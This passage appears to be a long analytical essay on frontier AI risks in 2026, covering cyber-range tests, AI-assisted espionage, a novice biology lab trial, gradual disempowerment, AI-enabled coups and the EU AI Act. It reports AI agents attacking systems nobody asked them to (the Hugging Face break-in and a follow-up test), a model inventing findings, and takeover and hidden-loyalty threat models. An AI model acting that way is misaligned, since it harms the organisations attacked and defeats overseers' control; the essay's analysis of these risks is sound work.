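These results address the objection that the models in the earlier test only had to find a route the testers had prepared, but not the objection about defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no real users. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.

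Other limits of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks they could do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their networks, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. His view is reasonable because many real companies are less careful than the fictional one in Zero Energy.

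### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical", in September. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, for which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

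OpenAI was judging its own product, but an outside test by the security company Irregular also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

### Finding a flaw to repair it or exploit it

A dual-use ability is one that people can use for both good and harm. Finding software flaws is the clearest example, because attackers and defenders need to find the same flaws. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI then began reporting them to the software's maintainers for repair. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a defensive use of the skill, in which AISI tested whether models could find mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems.

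Developers therefore can't remove the dangerous uses of this ability and keep the useful ones, since a model that can't recognise a flaw can't help anyone fix it. They can try to control who uses it. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and extend access to more defenders later. It admitted that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive work.

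### Attackers or defenders?

After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write and test a repair, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Suppose defenders get a new model four months before attackers do, find a flaw on the first day and publish a repair two weeks later. A company that installs the repair within a week is protected from attacks on that flaw more than three months before attackers get the model. A hospital that takes six months to install it is exposed for about two and a half months if the attackers also find the flaw on their first day.

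A four-month head start is realistic. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, was 4 to 7 months behind the best models. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. The head start could be shorter if criminals steal a model or get around the safeguards on a public one.

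When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to use this time by starting an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. That is good evidence that releasing such a model doesn't quickly lead to disaster, but weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, because OpenAI released its models with safeguards and attackers may need time to learn how to use the models.

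Low costs help both defenders and attackers. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a company with a similar network could have a model attack it every month for about $2,000 a year. But the company would still have to pay people to fix the weaknesses the model found. A criminal could buy a hundred runs at that price for less than $17,000 and might profit even if only one succeeded.

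The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited old kinds of weakness and could do only what ordinary attackers can, but AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So organisations that don't fix known faults are probably losing the most now. Haigh wants them to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports, and he admits that little of his advice is new.

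In the long run, defenders may have the advantage, because software makers can search their code for flaws before they release it and attackers can't. This helps less with the outdated software that many hospitals and public bodies still use. In August 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned in an open letter that there might be only months left to strengthen such systems.

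### From capability to real attacks

People were already using AI for serious attacks before Mythos Preview. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic said that a group of hackers had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. By its estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The hackers broke into a few of the targets. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented information, so the hackers had to check its results.

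Anthropic published few technical details, so its estimate of Claude's share is hard to check. But the case shows that a model doesn't have to complete a 20-hour attack alone to be useful to skilled spies. By AISI's conservative estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the month it detected the campaign, could do hacking tasks with 80% reliability only if they took an expert about 16 minutes or less. The hackers set the aim, chose the targets and made up for some of the model's weaknesses.

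Christiano's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI agents did damage that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. About 700 agents took part, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents exposed a limited amount of private data but, according to OpenAI, didn't affect customer data or services.

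Here the harmful aim came from the agents themselves. OpenAI's supervision also failed, since the company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is better evidence of danger inside AI companies, where testers sometimes remove safeguards, than of danger from public products.

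OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra is also the better hacker, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more inclined to attack. However, OpenAI wrote the test knowing what had gone wrong, and a model that passes it could still misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

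### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the Hugging Face incident could have been far worse. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his September 2026 essay, in which he accepts that "the economic damage was minimal". He warned that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, by which he meant a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, an exceptionally destructive cyberattack in 2017, cost about $10 billion.

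In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, several experts said that such a takeover was unlikely. Vishal Misra of Columbia University explained that the internet consists of many networks, with equipment from different makers and different operating systems, so no single flaw would give an attacker control of everything. This is a strong argument against a takeover of the entire internet, but a weaker one against Amodei's estimate of the cost. As Moshe Vardi of Rice University said, an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and many organisations depend on the same few products.

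John Thickstun of Cornell University thought the agents would also need enormous computing power, which they couldn't easily get without human help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running on OpenAI's computers, so a swarm might start with much of the computing power it needed. But OpenAI could switch those computers off, so the agents would have to find others for a takeover to last.

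At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the recent incidents as early warning shots. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Hassabis thought current systems could not yet do as much damage as might become possible in the coming years. He still expected that major incidents could begin as early as 2027 if companies and governments didn't improve their security. Amodei's 6-to-12-month window ends between March and September 2027, so he and Hassabis disagree less about timing than about how bad the first major incident might be.

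The damage so far fits Hassabis's description better. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had to take some online services offline for days after an attack, but it kept paying pensions and benefits and found no evidence that personal data had been lost. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though the government hasn't identified them. Some disruptions have nothing to do with AI. That same month, some Americans suspected that superintelligence was behind failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, but investigators and the companies traced them to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

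The low damage so far is only somewhat reassuring, because the models that solved Zero Energy are new and their developers restrict them. Their success on Zero Energy makes it more believable that AI agents could break into many companies. A *persistent* botnet would also require the agents to keep control while the owners of the hijacked computers tried to remove them, and no published test has shown that they can. Amodei said only that a swarm could be capable of this, so a year without such an attack wouldn't prove him wrong. AISI said in April that it was planning simulations with defenders who respond in real time, which would test his forecast better.

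## Biological weapons: a trial with novices in a laboratory

An AI agent can attack a computer network by itself, but a person has to do the laboratory work of growing a virus. Testers therefore need to measure what people can do with a model's help as well as what the model knows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Four of the 77 novices who had AI completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

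### Uplift and marginal risk

The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have. If a chatbot explains a technique that the person would have found in a textbook ten minutes later, the uplift is ten minutes. Marginal risk, the same comparison applied to a product, is the risk that releasing a model adds to existing risk.

AI companies often defend their products on these grounds. In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the *New York Times* that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one of the chatbots, said it answered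 questions he hadn't thought to ask. Public information doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what to look for, so the companies' defence depends on how far people get with only a search engine.

The baseline can also be another AI model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the comparison can't establish that by itself, because two equally helpful models would also produce similar results.

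A company that wants to know whether one more release changes anything can sensibly compare its model with rivals, but small increases add up across releases. If each of ten successive models made novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, every release would look harmless, and the tenth model would make them 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

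Active Site, a research non-profit, ran Hong and colleagues' trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet and all current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other group had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

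Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that can't replicate by itself.

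The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had also registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. This matters because in a trial with five tasks and many intermediate steps, researchers could otherwise pick their main outcome after seeing the results.

### Four successes against five

The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, or about 21% lower with AI. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the rate with AI would have been about 23% higher than the rate without.

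When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, or roughly 14 people and 31 people. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success. An effect of that size would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI greatly lowering the success rate and with AI more than doubling it, but they make a huge effect very unlikely. If AI had made novices ten times as likely to finish, about 50 of the 77 would have done so.

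More people completed individual tasks, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* shows:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The strongest evidence that AI helped is for keeping cells alive, which the AI group managed about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this with AI and 63% without. The difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons.

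After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that it helps at all. This analysis uses much more of the data, but the researchers chose it after they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

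The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. These models still seem more likely to provide a modest benefit than none.

### Knowing the answer and doing the work

The result surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

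Written tests had given people reason to expect more. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used AI scored 28%. They beat the experts, but even on a written test they got only about half as many answers right as the models did alone.

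The 28% comes from a study by Scale Labs (Scale AI's research division) and several partners. Novices with AI consistently beat novices who could only search the internet, and they beat trained experts on several tests. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from 5% to only 17%. Accuracy more than tripled, but that may help little in a task that fails unless every part is right.

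Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggle because they can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and people who used AI more were no more successful at keeping cells alive. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

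Written tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in these tests are no longer informative. But recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

### From instructions to a weapon

Even the nine people who completed the core tasks were far from having a weapon. The researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, and had chosen a virus that is simpler to make than influenza.

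One barrier is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak classify it by how long it takes to learn. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but need years to learn to diagnose failures that no document describes. They consider expert judgement a real obstacle and lack of basic laboratory skills a weak one. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices, but only 12% produced the virus.

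A weapon also requires suitable materials and some way to produce, stabilise and deliver the agent. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research and planning but much less with physical work. She points out that someone with a 50% chance of completing each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing all seven.

By her arithmetic, however, the chance of completing all seven steps would rise from 0.8% to about 9% if AI made each step 1.42 times as likely to succeed, which is the trial's estimate for a typical task. If AI helped that much with only two of the steps, the chance would be about 1.6%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the stages that the trial left out. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA can still work at those stages.

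Intent is also a barrier, since few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's fear that AI will supply the expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". His argument holds even if there are only a few such people among billions. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants already using several chatbots, including to design explosives.

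Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. For now, a person would most likely be the source of the harmful aim.

### Safeguards before proof

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025, they said they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the models do help. While models did worse than experts on written tests, companies could argue that the models were unlikely to replace an expert. They could no longer argue this by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. No large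 laboratory trial had yet tested whether models help novices in practice.

One of the trial's senior authors argues in a post for METR (2026) that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new models while it ran. Filters also take months to build. A company that waited for a clear result before starting on them could have a dangerous model on sale for much of that time. Acting early also fits Shevlane and colleagues' cautious rule of assuming that someone will misuse a model.

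In June 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim than "cannot rule out". It wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document about the models' abilities and risks, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with *novel* chemical or biological weapons.

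This is consistent with the trial, which tested novices with older models. A well-resourced group may already have a laboratory and trained staff, so it would face fewer of the obstacles that stopped the novices, and its experts would be better at spotting wrong answers. But Anthropic was assessing its own product. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts will probably be substantially harder to run.

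### Would newer models help more?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several options, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

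So the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, not 21% as it had appeared. Bad advice caused some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That is nearly a third, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, since people who found the right plan despite poor advice were probably more able than the others. The internet group had no chatbot to mislead it and still did only about as well as the AI group, so there must have been other obstacles.

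As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with that year's models, though Reflection has begun work on trials for its more capable models. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected.

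### Rare but enormous harms

People who favour precaution don't need to show that an attack is likely. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

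An increase of 0.4 percentage points means 400 more expected deaths in that year if an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, and 40,000 more if it would kill ten million. A single attack could outweigh decades without one, so the lack of attacks so far is only weak evidence that precautions are unnecessary.

This argument depends on a probability that nobody knows. The middle half of the forecasters' original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, and there is no record of similar attacks to narrow the range. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify any restriction, so the drawbacks of each precaution have to count as well. Some scientists warn that tight limits on AI in biology could hold back new medicines. Brian Hie of Stanford, for example, has used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria.

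A small risk can justify a filter that most biologists rarely notice, but a ban on AI help with virology would need much better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have chosen a middle option by vetting users who want access to advanced capabilities, though this doesn't limit who can use open-weight models.

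## Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people hand over work and decisions to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they have lost real influence over their future and can't get it back. This could happen without any AI system attacking anyone or escaping, and without the malicious people that filters and vetting protect against. It is the main alternative to the sudden takeover that Carlsmith analysed.

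### Why institutions serve people

Laws, elections and customers' choices all push governments and companies to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues add a less visible reason: these institutions can't function without people. A company needs workers, an army needs soldiers, and a government needs taxpayers and officials. Rulers who treat people too badly face strikes, desertion or a shrinking economy. This pressure works imperfectly, but it exists even in countries without elections.

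AI that did the same work more cheaply would remove much of the pressure on institutions to serve people. Workers would lose their wages, so companies would have less reason to make what former workers want. Culture might change too. An ideology that ruined everyone who held it used to die out, because it needed living, working people to spread it. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas whatever happened to their human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of otherwise sceptical rough notes, accepts this point about culture.

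Gradual disempowerment can happen even if nobody wants it, because those who don't delegate work to AI lose out to competitors who do. Suppose one law firm has people check each contract, which takes a week and costs $2,000, while a rival uses AI to do it in an hour for $50. The first firm will lose clients until it copies the second or closes. Armies and governments face similar pressure from their rivals. People could therefore hand over control quickly even if many of them would prefer to do it slowly.

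### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" when its government gets most of its income from a source like oil, and so depends less on taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put many governments in this position.

A hypothetical country has ten million workers, and its government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects $200 billion a year, but $180 billion of it comes from five AI firms of equal size and only $20 billion from people.

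| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from people's wages and spending | 80% | 10% |
| Extra revenue from schooling that raises wages and spending by 15% | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of the year's revenue lost in a one-month general strike | About 7% | Under 1% |

If the schooling costs $10 billion a year, it used to pay for itself and now loses $7 billion. The finance minister may care about children as much as before, but now needs a reason other than revenue to fund it. A general strike would now be a minor problem for the government, while losing a single AI firm would cost it 18% of its revenue. Suppose one of these firms threatens to move abroad unless the government drops a rule that officials must review important AI decisions, and the government gives in. Ten years later, few officials understand how the tax office or the police systems work, so a new government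 that wants to restore the rule has hardly anyone who can do the reviews.

The same government could also divide the $180 billion equally among the ten million former workers. Each would get $18,000 a year, and many might be better off than before. But they would depend on the government's goodwill, because they would have little to bargain with.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may still have the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The people of the imaginary country formally keep the right to decide because they still hold elections. But they have lost the other ways of getting the work done, so any decision to change course would be hard to carry out.

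Experience with oil suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy with good public services, though it probably helped that it was a democracy before it found oil. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison may understate what would happen if AI replaced them as well.

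### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another slow route to disaster, which she calls *accumulative*. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. The paper contrasts accumulative catastrophe with a *decisive* one, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

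Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media has made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has worn away trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a society not already weakened in these ways might have survived the same attack.

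Both scenarios unfold gradually, but Kasirzadeh's ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, and criminals and hostile states do some of the damage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might never reach such a point, and people could remain comfortable throughout.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the world is now much more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but it doesn't show that recovery would fail, since most economies recovered. Her argument is more convincing as a reason to stop treating everyday harms and existential risks as separate subjects, because fake media and distrust can make a later disaster harder to contain even if they don't threaten civilisation themselves.

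### Seizing power with fewer people

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a plot, but if institutions depended less on people, deliberately seizing power would also become easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, perhaps even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have always needed cooperation from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over in Moscow failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader who used obedient AI to run drones and ministries would need cooperation from far fewer people.

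Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train such loyalty into systems that others then use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Their proposed defences include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several parts of government access to powerful systems so that none has a monopoly.

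The usual questions about capability fit this risk better than they fit gradual disempowerment, because someone intends the harm and investigators can look for hidden loyalties in a particular model. If ordinary business decisions slowly moved power to a few owners, there would be no such evidence to find.

### What tests of single models would miss

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI being capable enough to replace people in nearly every important role, and on employers and governments using it that way. If AI did 95% of the work at a power station but only people could do the rest, those people could still shut the station down by striking, and might even gain bargaining power.

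None of this requires a *dangerous* capability. The model that replaces the tax officials in the imaginary country needs to be good at accounting and law, but it could score low on everything in Shevlane and colleagues' list. It could also do exactly what the tax office wants, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each AI system obey its operator would be enough to prevent this harm. The tax office treats people well partly because it needs them, and a perfectly obedient system would still do what the office wanted after the office stopped needing them.

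*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one path from AI capability to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people who can't afford basic necessities. Because no single system or event causes this harm, much of the work of preventing it has to come after development, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

Some of the warning signs would appear in economic statistics. The imaginary country's public accounts would show people's share of revenue falling from 80% to 10% years before anyone lost the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures of human influence across society. Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

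### Owners, voters and honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems own nothing and earn no wages, all income goes to these human owners, who would also decide what the economy produces because only they would have money to spend. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at over 50% and give the money to people.

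This is a serious gap in the economic part of the argument, because losing wages doesn't by itself transfer wealth to machines. But most people own very little capital. According to the notes, wealth and power could become extremely concentrated, but the few people at the top would not lose control too. The notes include a guess that, if AI reliably does what its developers intend, the disempowerment of *everyone* is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

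Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humanity as a whole might not be disempowered if a few dozen people still ruled, even if the other eight billion had no power. Ownership also protects people only as long as courts enforce it and owners can tell what their AI managers are doing with their money.

A simpler remedy is for voters to act through the law. If a large majority saw the danger, they could have laws passed to tax AI firms or keep people in important posts. This is probably a democracy's best protection, but it works only while officials carry out what legislators decide, so it is most reliable early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

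AI might help people notice gradual disempowerment. One objection to the concern is that presidents and company heads probably wouldn't let themselves lose power if a truthful AI could warn them. Only a few countries and companies lead the field, and they deal with one another repeatedly. Each can punish the others later for breaking an agreement, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

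Good advice doesn't remove the pressure to compete, though. An honest AI could tell the partners of the slow law firm that lawyers will lose influence if every firm delegates, and that their own firm will close if it alone refuses. They might believe both statements and still delegate. The notes themselves describe a world in which coordination fails, with about twenty leading AI companies in rival blocs and hundreds more firms that adapt those companies' models. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, while people who hold back from using AI control a shrinking share of the economy.

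It also matters whom the adviser serves. Workers won some of their rights through illegal strikes, but an assistant that a company provides under government rules might refuse to help plan one.

Handing decisions to AI may not be bad in itself. If AI became much wiser than people and shared their aims, insisting on human decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old make them. But people who delegate to AI stay in charge only if they can switch to an alternative, much as a patient who follows a surgeon's advice can find another surgeon.

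### Would institutions adapt?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh leave out resistance. In his view, both include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people form movements, go to court and change their minds. They also act on what they expect, as depositors do when they withdraw their money because they believe a bank will fail. Opposition could therefore begin long before AI has replaced most workers. The protests that led developers to cancel American data-centre projects in 2026 may be an early example.

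Jedlička thinks the fear of superhuman AI could cause major conflict whether or not such AI ever arrives, just as a bank run can destroy a sound bank. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". If he is right, the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe is less likely, but people could still end up with either more control or less.

History partly supports the objection. Industrial societies responded to the factory with trade unions, public schooling and wider voting rights. But ordinary people had leverage to demand these changes because factories needed workers and armies needed soldiers. Past adaptation is therefore good evidence about what happens while institutions still need people, but much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they appear, since a slow process leaves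 time to learn. That is sensible as long as someone is measuring the change and people act before they lose their leverage.

### Evidence on delegation and autonomy

Many people now use AI, but far fewer have given it authority over anything important. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, with usage above half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't lost any control, so these figures are weak evidence of disempowerment.

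*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by encouraging a delusion or writing a personal message that the user then sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Conversations that showed signs of potential distortion became more frequent over time, and users rated them more highly than others. The ratings support the worry that people may choose AI that weakens their judgement. But the researchers judged potential harm from transcripts and mostly couldn't see what happened to the users later.

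The doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided are better evidence of an actual loss, although a hospital could retrain them. Both studies concern individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about institutions. There seems to be no study yet of a government that serves its people worse because AI has made it less dependent on them. To look for early signs, researchers could check whether countries that collect a large share of their taxes from AI companies spend less on schools and health care as that share rises.

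## The EU AI Act: capability as a legal trigger

Gradual disempowerment could happen with models that score low on every dangerous capability, so a law triggered by such capabilities might never apply to it. The European Union's AI Act has such a trigger, but it also has rules that depend on what people use a system for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 with rules about uses. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, after ChatGPT became popular, and the Act became law in 2024.

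### Rules for uses and rules for models

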